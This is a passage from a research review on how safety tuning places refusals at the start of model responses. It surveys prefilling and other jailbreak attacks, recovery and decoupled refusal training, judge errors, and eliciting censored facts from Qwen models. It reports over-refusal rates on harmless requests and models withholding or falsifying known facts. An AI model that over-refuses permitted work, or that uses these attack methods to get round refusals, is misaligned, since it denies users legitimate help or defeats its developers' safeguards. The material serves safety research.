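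Scoring rules for safety tests give the conjecture a little support. *UpSafe$^\circ$C* (2025) uses a five-point scale that gives the second-best score to responses that offer a warning or keep to general information, and a worse score to related content without precautions or disclaimers. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) uses a similar scale that includes warnings among the milder responses and gives lower scores to engagement "without clear safety awareness".

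Both scales reserve their worst scores for direct, full cooperation, so a detailed harmful answer shouldn't avoid those scores just by adding a warning. But a judge has to weigh the warning against the content, and the wording allows it to count the warning in the response's favour. If a developer used such a judge to label training data, training could reward the model for adding warnings. However, these scales are instructions for automated judges, not evidence of what human raters preferred when companies trained their assistants.

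### Measuring divergence at the end

Per-token KL divergence could show whether safety tuning has most of its effect at the end of a response, but the published curves don't show this. Bach and colleagues plot only about the first 20 tokens. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) plots 512 tokens, but it compares Qwen3-0.6B with the same model given a safety prompt, so it measures the effect of the prompt rather than of tuning. It also counts positions from the start of the response.

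*SAVeR$^2$* averages the divergence at each position over the responses that reach that position. Like earlier curves, the average mixes the endings of some responses with the middles of others. Its late points also come only from the longest responses, so a rise or fall there could be due to which responses remain.

Lin and colleagues provide the best available hint. They also measured the probability that the base model gave to each token the tuned model chose, and found that it kept rising through the response and came close to 1 at late positions. This would be hard to reconcile with a large second peak covering whole closing paragraphs, but not with a narrow one, which would fit the shift they found in "Remember".

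*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* leads to a similar expectation. Under its theorem, the tuned model stays close to the base model at all later positions, so there can be no second peak. But the theorem assumes that the base model can predict those later tokens. That assumption may hold for the second word of a stock warning but fail for the first, because a base model that had finished the answer might well have stopped.

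With invented numbers, suppose that at the end of the body a base model gives the end token a probability of 0.80, the start of a warning 0.05 and everything else 0.15. In the tuned model, these are 0.40, 0.50 and 0.10. The KL divergence at that position, treating each group as a single token, is

0.40 × ln(0.40/0.80) + 0.50 × ln(0.50/0.05) + 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.15) ≈ 0.83 nats.

If the base model can complete the warning once it has begun, the divergence falls back to almost nothing. Tuning would have produced a whole closing paragraph by changing only whether the model begins the warning, much as a few words at the start of a response can produce a whole refusal. This is also conjecture, but researchers could test it with models they can already download.

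The test would record the divergence at every position, including the end token, in a tuned model's own complete responses to risky requests. Marking where the body of each response ends and lining the responses up at that point would work better than counting back from the last token. Counting back would help, but it would blur the result, because warnings differ in length and the important decision comes before the first word of the warning. Complete answers with warnings, complete answers without them, and refusals would need separate curves.

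As with the opening, a peak at the end could come from style, since Lin and colleagues found that tuned models often close by inviting further questions. A chat model without safety tuning would again be a better comparison than a base model. The same responses to harmless requests would show how much of the peak remains when there is nothing to warn about.

One remaining problem is that certain words might diverge wherever they appear. *Reducing the Safety Tax* includes a technique that would help. For each frequent token, it averages the divergence at the positions where that token occurs and subtracts that average from the divergence observed for the token itself. Applied to closings, the technique could show whether "Remember" stands out because it comes at the end or because tuned models favour the word everywhere.

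## What happens when training puts the refusal somewhere else

If refusals cluster at the start of a response because developers write their safety data that way, changing the data should change how a model refuses. Several groups have tested this. Their experiments are better evidence about cause than measurements of finished models, because the researchers change the data and keep most other things the same.

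Safety data follow a strong pattern. In one public dataset, 1,922 of 2,163 responses consisted of a stock refusal and an explanation. In *Refuse without Refusal* (September 2026), Minji Kim and Hyounghun Kim trained models on responses with these two parts rearranged.

### Moving the refusal sentence

Kim and Kim took 256 examples from the dataset and had a language model rewrite each response in several versions, with the refusal sentence at the beginning, in the middle or at the end and the other wording nearly unchanged. Another version omitted the refusal sentence and kept only the reasons. They then trained copies of four base models on each version, mixed with 1,024 ordinary instructions and responses.

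The table shows how often each model complied with requests from XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as asking where to shoot a good photo.

| Base model | Refusal at the beginning | In the middle | At the end | Reasons only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 58% | 60% | 71% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 49% | 57% | 60% | 75% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 44% | 56% | 54% | 68% |
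| Qwen2.5-7B | 37% | 61% | 61% | 65% |

The Llama model complied with only 2% to 3% of the plainly harmful requests in another set, AdvBench, wherever training placed the refusal sentence. No model in the table complied with more than 4%. Training the model to put the refusal first therefore caused many more false refusals with almost no gain in safety on direct requests.

Moving the refusal sentence away from the beginning produced nearly all the benefit, since putting it in the middle or at the end gave similar results. The effect was less consistent on a second set of harmless requests, where Gemma complied with 51% whether the refusal came at the beginning or in the middle.

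The models trained on reasons alone still withheld harmful content, but they moralised instead of refusing. When asked how to blow up a house, the Llama version replied that this was illegal and dangerous, and suggested a professional for any problems with the home. The models may have become slightly less safe, because Llama and Mistral each complied with 6% of a second set of harmful requests, MaliciousInstruct, compared with 2% for Llama and 0% for Mistral after training with an opening refusal. When GPT-5.1 judged the responses, the differences were at most three percentage points, and neither type of training was consistently safer.

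The experiment changed where the models learned to put a refusal sentence, but they still had to start either objecting or answering at the first token. Even training responses that ended with "I cannot" began with reasons against the request, not with a harmful answer. The results therefore show how an opening refusal affects a model's judgement of requests, but not whether a model trained on late refusals would stop an answer it had already started.

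### How a stock phrase becomes a trigger

Kim and Kim attribute the false refusals to models relying on surface cues, such as particular words, instead of a request's meaning. Words like "shoot" and "kill" appear often in harmful requests. If the same stock sentence follows all these requests in training, a model can learn to produce it whenever those words appear. Reasons for refusing vary from one request to the next, so a model needs to use more of the request to predict them.

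Adding "Thank you for asking!" to the start of every training response in the reasons-only version lowered Llama's compliance with XSTest requests from 71% to 44%, close to the 39% with an opening refusal, even though the phrase has nothing to do with safety. When a user asked how to fix a cracked pipe, the model trained with the phrase thanked them, warned that pipes could be dangerous and recommended a plumber, while the model trained without it explained how to use epoxy putty.

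Pretraining doesn't easily explain this result, since thanks, unlike apologies, don't lead to refusals in ordinary writing. The phrase must have begun to trigger refusals because of the safety examples, where it preceded an explanation of why something was harmful.

Other tests support the link with particular words, though less clearly. In one, Kim and Kim added the refusal sentence only to the roughly 51 training responses whose requests contained a chosen word. Llama's compliance with harmless requests containing that word fell from 88% to 72% for "shoot" and from 64% to 52% for "steal". For "money", it fell from 60% to 36%, but compliance with "money" requests also fell to 42% when the refusal sentence was paired with any of the other four words, so much of that drop was not specific to "money".

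They also measured entropy, which is low when a model concentrates its probability on a few tokens and high when it spreads it over many. For AdvBench requests, the entropy of Llama's first token was 0.04 after training with the refusal sentence and 1.11 after training on reasons alone. For the harmless XSTest requests, it was 0.25 and 0.84. Training with the refusal sentence made the model much more certain of its first token, even when a refusal was the wrong response.

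Varying the wording of refusals is not a reliable fix for false refusals, so the repeated phrase can't be their only cause. Using fifteen different phrasings raised Llama's compliance on XSTest from 39% to 55% but left Gemma's at 44%. It also raised Mistral's compliance with harmful AdvBench requests from 1% to 10%.

Length doesn't explain the results either. Kim and Kim cut each explanation to its first sentence, which made the training responses about as long as a bare refusal. Llama then complied with 74% of XSTest requests, compared with 48% after training on refusal sentences alone.

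They tried different positions only on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and only with 256 safety examples. They compared responses with and without the sentence on larger models and with more safety examples as well. Removing the sentence raised compliance on XSTest from 50% to 75% for Llama-3.1-70B and from 42% to 79% for Qwen2.5-72B. For Llama-3.1-8B with 2,048 safety examples, it raised compliance from 35% to 70%.

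These models are still poor substitutes for a commercial assistant. Meta's own tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B complied with 85% of XSTest requests and 7% of AdvBench requests, with fewer false refusals than any version Kim and Kim trained from the same base model. A model can evidently avoid most false refusals after much more extensive tuning, but it isn't clear how Meta achieved this because it hasn't published its training data.

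### Training on answers that turn into refusals

Qi and colleagues tested whether a model can learn to refuse later in a response by putting harmful text before the refusal in its training examples. They collected 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on them. Half of the time, the training response was an ordinary refusal. Otherwise, it began with 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer and then switched abruptly to the refusal. They trained the model to predict only the refusal tokens, so it didn't learn to write the harmful part.

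These responses don't read like natural text. Qi and colleagues point out that people are unlikely to write them and that a model would rarely generate them during preference training.

The extra training greatly reduced attack success, including for attacks that don't prefill the response.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Five harmful tokens prefilled | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Forty harmful tokens prefilled | 57.0% | 4.5% |
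| Optimised suffix added to AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Repeated sampling under varied settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's general ability fell only slightly. In a comparison of answers to everyday instructions, its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%, and its scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge barely changed. *Any-Depth Alignment*, which also tested models with this kind of training, reports more false refusals on Llama-2. But the trained Gemma-2-9B refused 12.8% of XSTest requests, slightly below the original model's 14.0%.

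Qi and colleagues then varied the maximum length of the harmful openings in the training examples. The table's columns show attack success after different numbers of prefilled tokens.

| Longest harmful opening in training | 5 tokens | 20 tokens | 40 tokens | 160 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No such examples | 42.1% | 56.1% | 57.0% | 47.9% |
| 5 tokens | 3.0% | 30.6% | 41.8% | 40.0% |
| 25 tokens | 0.9% | 6.4% | 15.2% | 22.7% |
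| 100 tokens | 2.8% | 3.4% | 4.5% | 6.7% |

This is the best causal evidence that training data determine how far into a response the protection reaches. Most of the protection ended soon after the depth covered in training. If the model had simply benefited from more safety training, training on openings of up to five tokens should have helped about as much after 40 prefilled tokens as after five. Some protection did extend further, since training on openings of up to 25 tokens more than halved attack success after 160 prefilled tokens. The model seems to have learned something about harmful text in general, as well as where it appeared in training.

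The experiment began with a model that Meta had already tuned, because Meta's training pipeline isn't public. It shows that new data can extend a tuned model's protection, but it didn't test what a base model would learn if its first safety data contained refusals that come late in a response.

### Decoupled refusal training

In *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024), Yuan and colleagues started from base models. They blamed models' failure to refuse later in a response on a refusal position bias in safety data, where words such as "sorry" almost always appear among the first few tokens. The tuned models had the same bias. Under six kinds of attack, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 478 times within its first five tokens and twice after that. For Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the counts were 441 and two.

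Yuan and colleagues give two reasons why this is a problem. First, the model has to decide from the request alone, which may disguise its purpose. If a harmful request looks like a programming exercise, for instance, the harm may become obvious only as the model writes the answer. Second, ordinary training never shows the model how to refuse at that point.

Their method, decoupled refusal training, has two parts. One resembles the recovery examples, with a harmful opening of random length followed by a safe response. The other trains the model to make "sorry" more likely as the next word at every point in the harmful answer. If *q* is the request, *r* the safe response and *h* the harmful answer, the loss is

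L = −ln P(*r* | *q*, *h* before position *k*) − Σ ln P("sorry" | *q*, *h* before position *t*),

where *k* is chosen at random and the sum runs over every position *t* in the harmful answer. A 200-token harmful answer therefore provides one full example of recovery and 200 separate lessons in starting one.

Yuan and colleagues trained models on 60,000 ordinary examples and 3,000 harmful requests. For Llama-3-70B, average attack success across the six attacks was 70.6% after standard safety training and 8.8% with their method. For a Mistral model that combines eight smaller networks, the averages were 79.1% and 8.7%. Average helpfulness scores changed by half a point or less.

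Including harmful answers in the training data does not fully explain the improvement from decoupled training. DPO also used the harmful answers, as rejected responses. On requests disguised as code, attacks on Llama-3-70B succeeded 21.5% of the time after decoupled training and at least 73.0% of the time after every other method tested, including DPO. In a test without the chat format, training on recovery examples was the best alternative, but attacks still succeeded 25.0% of the time, compared with 4.0% for decoupled training.

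The comparison supports training refusals at many positions, but it doesn't completely isolate the effect of position, because the new loss also gives the model far more practice at refusing per harmful request. The helpfulness tests covered school mathematics, general knowledge and everyday instructions, so they are unlikely to reveal many refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

### Holding the first five tokens in place

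The second intervention by Qi and colleagues was the constraint that mainly protects the first five tokens during later fine-tuning. It weakens training at a position once the model has moved too far from its original prediction there. If *R* is the new probability of the training token divided by its original probability, the method multiplies the ordinary gradient by

weight = 2 / (1 + *R*^β),

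where β sets the strength of the constraint. The weight is 1 at the start, when *R* is 1. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for all later tokens. Once training has made a token ten times as likely as before, its weight is about 0.48 at the first position, 0.02 at the next four and 0.89 after that. The model can go on changing the body of its responses after its opening has almost stopped moving.

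They compared this with constraints of equal strength at every position. The last two columns show how well the model learned two harmless tasks, summarising conversations and solving school mathematics problems. Higher scores are better.

| Constraint during fine-tuning | Attack success after harmful training | Summary score | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 51.7% | 41.7% |
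| Mainly on the first five tokens | 4.6% | 50.1% | 37.4% |
| Weak at every position (β = 0.1) | 86.2% | 51.7% | 39.4% |
| Medium at every position (β = 0.5) | 7.2% | 49.8% | 34.8% |
| Strong at every position (β = 2) | 0.5% | 42.5% | 2.1% |

A strong constraint throughout the response kept the model safe but ruined its ability to do mathematics, which had been 25.5% accurate before any fine-tuning. Concentrating the constraint on the opening kept the model nearly as safe and did much less damage to its mathematics. One would expect this if refusals depend on the first few tokens and most useful learning happens on later ones.

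The table has no comparison in which later tokens are strongly constrained and the opening is left free. It therefore shows that protecting the opening is enough to preserve most refusals, but not that protecting other positions would fail. The result also depended on increasing the size of the updates gradually over the first ten training steps. Without this gradual increase, attack success under the same constraint was 29.1%.

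### Reopening the response

*Any-Depth Alignment* checks for refusals as the model writes, without changing the safety data or the model's weights. At intervals, the software pauses the response, copies it, and adds to the copy the template tokens that normally open an assistant's turn. The model then continues the copy for up to 20 tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software stops the response and shows the refusal. Otherwise, it discards the copy and the response continues.

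With 500 tokens of a harmful answer already in place, the original Gemma-2-9B model refused 0.4% of AdvBench requests, while a version with recovery training refused 58.1%. The original model refused 90.8% when the template tokens were inserted.

Both tests of the original model used the same weights and the same harmful text, so the difference came from the inserted tokens. Ordinary tuning seems to have tied refusal to the template's start-of-turn marker rather than to the first few positions after the user's request.

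A second version uses a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations at the inserted tokens, instead of waiting for the model to write a refusal. For most of the models tested, the probe distinguished harmful from harmless responses with more than 99.5% accuracy. A probe that used the last token of the response itself did worse. In the test with 500 harmful tokens, the probe at the inserted tokens stopped every AdvBench response from Gemma.

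The probe is good evidence that the information is available, but it acts as an outside filter, so it can stop a response that the model would have finished. The version that waits for a written refusal is better evidence of the model's own behaviour, and it worked less well on models with weaker safety tuning, such as one of DeepSeek's smaller reasoning models.

On models with about 8 billion parameters, each use of the probe took only around 25 milliseconds and added only 2 to 3 megabytes of memory, however long the response was. It wrongly stopped 0.4% of XSTest responses from Gemma, compared with 6.2% for the version that waits for a refusal. Some harmful text may reach the user before a check stops the response, and anyone who runs a downloaded model can turn the checks off.

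### An early decision without the stock refusal

*ShallowDefend*, from October 2026, tries to make better use of the opening's large influence. The model begins each response with a line about what the user really wants and whether helping could cause harm. On the next line it writes its decision to comply or refuse, and then it writes its reply.

The researchers trained this behaviour with reinforcement learning on conversations in which the harmful purpose emerged over several turns. In the simpler version, the model earned a reward if its last decision matched the known type of the conversation and a reply followed, so no judge had to read the reply. A second version used a judge's verdict as the reward and gave the model a third option, to redirect the user safely.

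The table shows results for the simpler version. The first column of figures is the average share of safe responses across five sets of conversations, and the other two are false refusal rates.

| Model | Safe responses | False refusals, XSTest | False refusals, XSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, original | 59.9% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained | 90.4% | 20.4% | 54.4% |
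| Qwen3-8B, original | 46.1% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 93.4% | 26.4% | 56.8% |

The safety gains are large, and scores on general knowledge and reasoning hardly changed. But the loss of helpfulness, which the researchers call modest, seems larger than that, since both trained models refused more than half of the harmless requests in XSB, another set designed to provoke false refusals.

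The rise in false refusals complicates the account based on stock phrases, because *ShallowDefend* puts an assessment of the request before the decision, much as the reasons-only data put an explanation where the refusal had been. The assessment did help, since a version without it refused even more harmless requests. But the harmless conversations used in training were ordinary dialogues and may have included few that sounded dangerous, so a model could still learn to refuse too readily, even if it assesses each request first.

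Replacing the decision line with "refuse" made even the untrained models, which had only the instructions for the format, reply safely in every case. This is equivalent to starting a base model's reply with "I cannot". Replacing the line with "comply" made the untrained models much less safe. The trained models stayed safer than the untrained ones, and one trained version of Llama was almost unaffected, so the training had changed the reply as well as the decision.

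When the researchers inserted "refuse" and then prefilled part of a harmful answer, a few tokens of that answer undid most of the untrained models' safety. The trained Llama models withstood more harmful text, and their safety declined gradually as the text grew longer. Training helped Qwen only slightly, and with enough harmful text the trained version was no safer than the untrained one.

### Further training and stronger attacks

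Protection later in a response may be easier to lose than an opening refusal. After Qi and colleagues fine-tuned their recovery-trained model on harmless summaries, its attack success rate on plain requests was only 2.1%, compared with 23.4% for the ordinary chat model after the same fine-tuning. But *Any-Depth Alignment* reports that 50 steps of ordinary instruction training cut a similarly protected Gemma model's refusal rate from 90% to 10% when 100 harmful tokens were prefilled.

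The two results are compatible, because a model can keep refusing plain requests after it has lost the ability to recover from a harmful start. They show that testing a fine-tuned model only on plain requests can miss this loss. The results come from different models and training data, so they don't prove that late refusals are always more fragile.

Recovery training also offers limited protection when someone fine-tunes a model on harmful answers. Attack success rose to 55.2% in the model that Qi and colleagues had protected, compared with 88.9% in the ordinary model. Adding the constraint on the first five tokens reduced it to 5.2%. The constraint works only if the company running the fine-tuning applies it, because anyone with a downloaded copy can leave it out.

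Some attacks hide the harm in the request instead of changing how the response begins. When Qi and colleagues tested requests disguised as code, recovery training reduced attack success from 82.5% to 53.5%, a much smaller improvement than for prefilling. *Any-Depth Alignment* reports that one automated method of rewording requests succeeded 92% of the time on the original Gemma-2-9B and 94% after recovery training. A model trained to recover from harmful text still has to recognise the text as harmful. Recovery training also helped less when the harmful text came partway through a refusal, the weakness that adversarial safety alignment was designed to correct.

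Most attacks in these studies were fixed or used standard methods. *ShallowDefend* used scripted conversations in place of attackers who could change their approach after seeing the new format, and acknowledges this as an open limitation. Jailbreaks written by people were the hardest test, and the simpler version of the method responded safely to 58.5% of them with Llama and 75.2% with Qwen.

Larger models can learn to refuse later in a response, at least when they are trained to do so. Yuan and colleagues applied decoupled training to Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already tuned for safety, and the average attack success rate fell from 34.9% to 2.2%. The model's scores fell by 2.6 percentage points in mathematics and 3.5 in a comparison of general answers.

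Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, refused less than 25% of AdvBench requests after 100 harmful tokens. With the template tokens inserted, it refused over 95%, even after 500 harmful tokens. Its safety training is not public, so we can't tell whether the position of refusals in its training data caused this result. To find out, researchers would need to run a comparison like Kim and Kim's on a model of that size, with harmful text before the late refusals and prefilling among the tests.

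## Whether the text that comes out is what the model was holding back

When someone gets past a refusal and the model writes a long answer, that answer may contain knowledge that tuning had suppressed. It may also be a weaker version of that knowledge, or a plausible invention by a model that never learned the answer. People tend to describe all three as what the model was holding back. Most attack success rates don't separate them either, because the judge only labels each response as harmful or safe.

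Some judges get even that label wrong, and the opening of the response can be the reason.

### How an opening refusal misleads a judge

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (*Style Over Substance*, 2026) tested eight judges in September 2026. They took 600 responses from a public collection, half harmful answers and half refusals, and added fixed text before or after each one. They designed six of the nine additions to make harmful answers sound safer and three to make refusals sound dangerous. The response itself did not change, so a judge that graded its content should have given the same verdict every time.

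In this paired design, each judge scored the same response with and without the addition, so differences in topic or quality between responses can't explain a changed verdict. The flip rate is the share of a judge's correct verdicts that became wrong after the addition.

Judges can also give different verdicts on identical text. Zhou and colleagues measured this by having the judges score each original response three times, except for Llama Guard 4, where they used repeated scores of the altered responses. The noise floor is the share of responses on which the three verdicts were not all the same. A flip rate means little unless it is clearly higher than the noise floor.

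The table shows the noise floors, and the flip rates for three of the additions to harmful answers.

| Judge | Noise floor | Brief refusal first | Claim of educational use first | Moralising ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, ordinary grading prompt | 0.5% | 19.9% | 1.0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, stricter grading prompt | 0.5% | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.3% | 8.3% | 12.3% | 0% |
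| DeepSeek-Chat | 4.8% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 0% |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.0% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0% |

With the ordinary grading prompt, the brief refusal turned 58 of GPT-4o-mini's 291 correct "unsafe" verdicts into "safe". Random variation explains little of this, since the flip rate was still 18.2% when the researchers scored each altered response three times and took the majority verdict. But the added text also included a short phrase presenting the rest of the response as hypothetical, so the refusal may not account for the whole effect.

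The first two rows use the same model with different instructions. The ordinary prompt already includes instructions to grade content instead of tone, and a warning that a refusal followed by operational detail is still unsafe. The stricter prompt is shorter, with instructions to ignore tone, disclaimers and framing, and to look only for specific, convincing and actionable harmful content. Switching to it cut the flip rate from 19.9% to 1.7%.

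These errors could distort research on whether a model that starts by refusing keeps refusing. A response that opens with a refusal and then gives harmful content is good evidence that the opening doesn't control the rest. GPT-4o-mini with the ordinary prompt would miss some of these responses, so relying on it would make opening refusals look more effective than they are.

The moralising ending did not make any of the eight judges change a correct verdict. It led Llama Guard 4 to change 16 verdicts on harmful answers from "safe" to "unsafe". This is some evidence against the worry that judges rate harmful answers as safer when they close with a warning. However, this ending described the information as dangerous, which may have helped the judge recognise the harm. The additions did not include a milder closing, such as advice to see a professional.

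The results also don't establish that text sways judges at the start of a response but not at the end. A paragraph of ethical reflection placed before the answer flipped 4.8% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts under the ordinary prompt, but it was worded differently from the moralising ending, and the researchers didn't test the same text in both positions. A length limit also cut off about 60% of the responses mid-sentence, so the ending often followed an obvious break.

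Two people, one of them a study author, checked 100 of the changed verdicts, though the other person saw only part of the sample. They confirmed 90 as errors by the judge. The remaining ten came from mistakes in the original collection's labels. The judges were small or mid-range chat models, so the results may not apply to the strongest models available in 2026.

### What jailbreaks do to the quality of an answer

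A judge may correctly recognise harmful content and still give full marks to an answer that would help nobody. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, came across this problem when they tried to reproduce a jailbreak with a reported success rate of 43% on GPT-4. The responses they got were generally vacuous or incoherent. They built a judge that takes usefulness into account:

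score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A response that doesn't refuse and gets 0.25 for being specific and 0.5 for being convincing scores 0.375. A rule that counts every non-refusal as a success would give it 1.

Souly and colleagues compared several judges with human ratings of 1,361 responses. On a scale from 0 to 1, searching for stock refusal phrases overstated the success of jailbreaks by an average of 0.48. An earlier method that asked GPT-4 to rate harmfulness overstated it by 0.21, and their own new judge by 0.01. Jailbreak success rates from before 2025 may therefore count many answers of little use as successes, especially where researchers only searched for refusal phrases.

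When a jailbroken model answers poorly, it may still be holding something back while appearing to comply, or the jailbreak may have made the request harder to follow. Two experiments with 37 jailbreaks showed that the jailbreaks were at least partly responsible.

In the first experiment, Souly and colleagues sent the altered harmful requests to Dolphin, a model whose developer had used further training to remove its safety tuning. Dolphin would have answered the plain requests, so safety tuning couldn't explain a drop in quality. In the second, they altered 171 harmless exam questions in the same ways and gave them to GPT-4o, which had no reason to refuse. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that best overcame other models' refusals tended to produce worse answers. A poor answer after a jailbreak may therefore understate the model's knowledge.

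A high score doesn't prove that the model has knowledge of the subject either. The judge rates whether a response is convincing, so a fluent but made-up response can score high when the judge lacks the facts to check it.

In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by making models refuse questions with known answers. They instructed some Llama 3.1 models not to answer questions on biology or mathematics, and fine-tuned others to refuse them. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they used the model's existing safety tuning, rewording school mathematics problems to involve weapons or crime without changing the calculation. The model refused 92.8% of these problems.

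They then applied eight jailbreaks and checked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the fraction of the model's original accuracy that disappears:

tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy.

Accuracy after the jailbreak covers only the questions the model answers, so remaining refusals don't increase the tax. If a model gets 90% of questions right before it learns to refuse them, and 45% of those it answers after a jailbreak, the tax is 50%.

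The tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%, and was highest for methods in which another language model rewrote the request. Jailbreaks that got past refusals about equally often could differ greatly in how many of the resulting answers were correct.

Further fine-tuning to undo the refusals had little effect on accuracy. This suggests that training a model to refuse left its ability to answer mostly intact, which fits the evidence that abilities survive tuning. The retraining used correct answers to questions in the same subjects, so it may also have taught the model something. But that can't explain why models that were only instructed not to answer regained their full accuracy when a second instruction cancelled the first. However, an instruction is a much weaker test than safety tuning because it doesn't change the model.

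The eight methods did not include prefilling, the most relevant method for a refusal that depends on its opening. Prefilling should confuse the model less than methods that rewrite or disguise the request, because it leaves the request unchanged. A success rate for prefilling doesn't test this educated guess.

Jailbreaks reduce accuracy much less in newer models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried 28 jailbreaks on five sets of harmless biology questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6, with maximum reasoning, lost 7.7%. The strongest jailbreak they tested reduced Opus's accuracy by only 2%.

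Nikolić and colleagues had found no such improvement between Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. The choice of jailbreaks may explain the difference. In the newer study, 19 of the 28 jailbreaks encoded the request, and the more capable Claude models were better at decoding it.

Jailbreaking also impaired recall less than reasoning. Across all the models, the average loss was 12.0% on the questions that required the least reasoning and 21.8% on those that required the most. In a preliminary test on a task with many steps, a version of Opus 4.6 trained only to be helpful lost 40%. A jailbroken model may therefore recall a fact correctly but make mistakes when reasoning from it.

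Zhu and colleagues used harmless questions, so the models had nothing to withhold. Their results show how much a jailbreak impairs a model, but not whether a model deliberately gives a weaker answer when the subject is dangerous.

In an online discussion of the 2024 experiments on base-model refusals, someone who tests models for dangerous capabilities wrote that fine-tuning usually draws out better answers than jailbreaks or worked examples, even when those methods have stopped the model from refusing. They said the gap is largest for extreme requests, such as plans for mass killing, and much smaller for ordinary crimes.

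If a jailbreak only confused the model, it should worsen the answers to both kinds of request by a similar amount. The reported pattern would therefore suggest that some suppression continues into the body of the answer. But the tester published no figures, and extreme requests may be harder to answer.

The reworded mathematics problems could help test this. Nikolić and colleagues also wrote versions about unicorns and magic potions, to check that an unusual theme alone didn't make the problems too hard. Claude's accuracy on the harmful versions after a jailbreak was up to 26% lower than its accuracy on the whimsical versions without one. Applying the same jailbreak to both versions would show how much of that loss came from the harmful theme.

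### Political facts that survive censorship

Answers to dangerous requests are hard to check without expert knowledge, and publishing the correct answers could be harmful. Censored history is easier to study because the facts are public. Chinese developers train many of their models to avoid certain political subjects, and researchers can download some of these models and try to recover the information they contain about those subjects.

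Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, tested two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 90 questions on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests, Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs. They used an uncensored OpenAI model to compile more than 1,500 facts and a Google model to check them. They asked the Qwen3 models each question ten times and counted how many of the facts the responses mentioned or contradicted.

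The smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, gave 26% of the facts across its ten responses. After fine-tuning on general examples of honesty, it gave 73%. The examples were unrelated to the censored subjects, so the model must have known most of the additional facts already. Lucky guesses could hardly explain a rise this large across 90 questions, though they could explain an occasional match.

Casademunt and colleagues started with 960 questions and chose those on which Qwen3-32B was least accurate, so the baseline figure does not measure censorship in general. They also preferred questions the model sometimes answered truthfully over questions it always refused. This made it more likely that the model knew the facts, but it also means the results may not apply to subjects on which the model never tells the truth.

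Some of the most effective methods did not encourage honesty. Showing the models 16 of their own correct answers to unrelated questions helped a great deal, but so did filling the conversation with ordinary chat. Fine-tuning on a standard chat dataset also made the answers more truthful. These methods may work partly because they weaken whatever the models learned about censorship.

Prefilling the response also produced more correct facts, but on the smaller model it produced more false statements too. The text that follows a changed opening can therefore mix suppressed knowledge with falsehoods the model learned to give instead. Casademunt and colleagues could tell the two apart only because they had a list of the correct facts.

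The models could also tell truthful responses from untruthful ones to some extent. When the researchers presented a model's response as another model's and asked whether it was accurate, the censored models did nearly as well as the uncensored OpenAI model. They evidently had access to information that contradicted their own answers. Asking a model directly whether it had just said anything false was less reliable, and the smaller model reported falsehoods more often after truthful responses than after untruthful ones.

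The results were similar for much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Qwen3.5-397B. Worked examples made their answers far more truthful, but no method removed every falsehood from any model.

Earlier studies also found that facts survive censorship, though with less direct evidence. *Steering the CensorShip* changed the activations of a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 that had refused to discuss Tiananmen, and the model then listed reasons why the subject is taboo. Naseh and colleagues gave the prompts that R1 had suppressed to DeepSeek-V3, a model that contributed to R1's training, and V3 suppressed only about 13% of them. This suggests that R1's training added much of the censorship, although almost any other model would suppress fewer of these prompts, since they were chosen because R1 had suppressed them.

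Whether a model gives the truth a higher probability than a falsehood can also depend on the fact. *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (2026) compared the probabilities that an 8-billion-parameter model gave to true and false statements. The model gave a much higher probability to the true statement that the government had used military force against civilian protesters at Tiananmen than to a false alternative. But it gave a falsehood a higher probability than the true statement that China censors discussion of the massacre. The model may have learned one of these facts better than the other, but it plainly retained some knowledge of the subject.

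As R1's responses showed, political censorship often changes the body of an answer, so it is a poor analogy for a refusal that depends on its first few words. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result for DeepSeek, which returned an error message or an empty response for only 12 of 646 sensitive topics. The censorship also depends more on whether a topic is politically sensitive than on whether it is dangerous. In an example from *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025), Qwen 2.5 32B refused queries that were sensitive in China but answered similar ones about France.

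A model's account of its own censorship can be wrong, like any other answer. China Media Project's *Tokens of AI Bias* (2026) describes how researchers used forced text to expose a model's reasoning. The model produced a list of instructions to itself, including to focus on China's achievements and avoid criticism. This fits other evidence that such models slant their answers despite having more information. But the model may have made up the list, because models continue forced text with whatever seems to fit.

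### Models that never learned the answer

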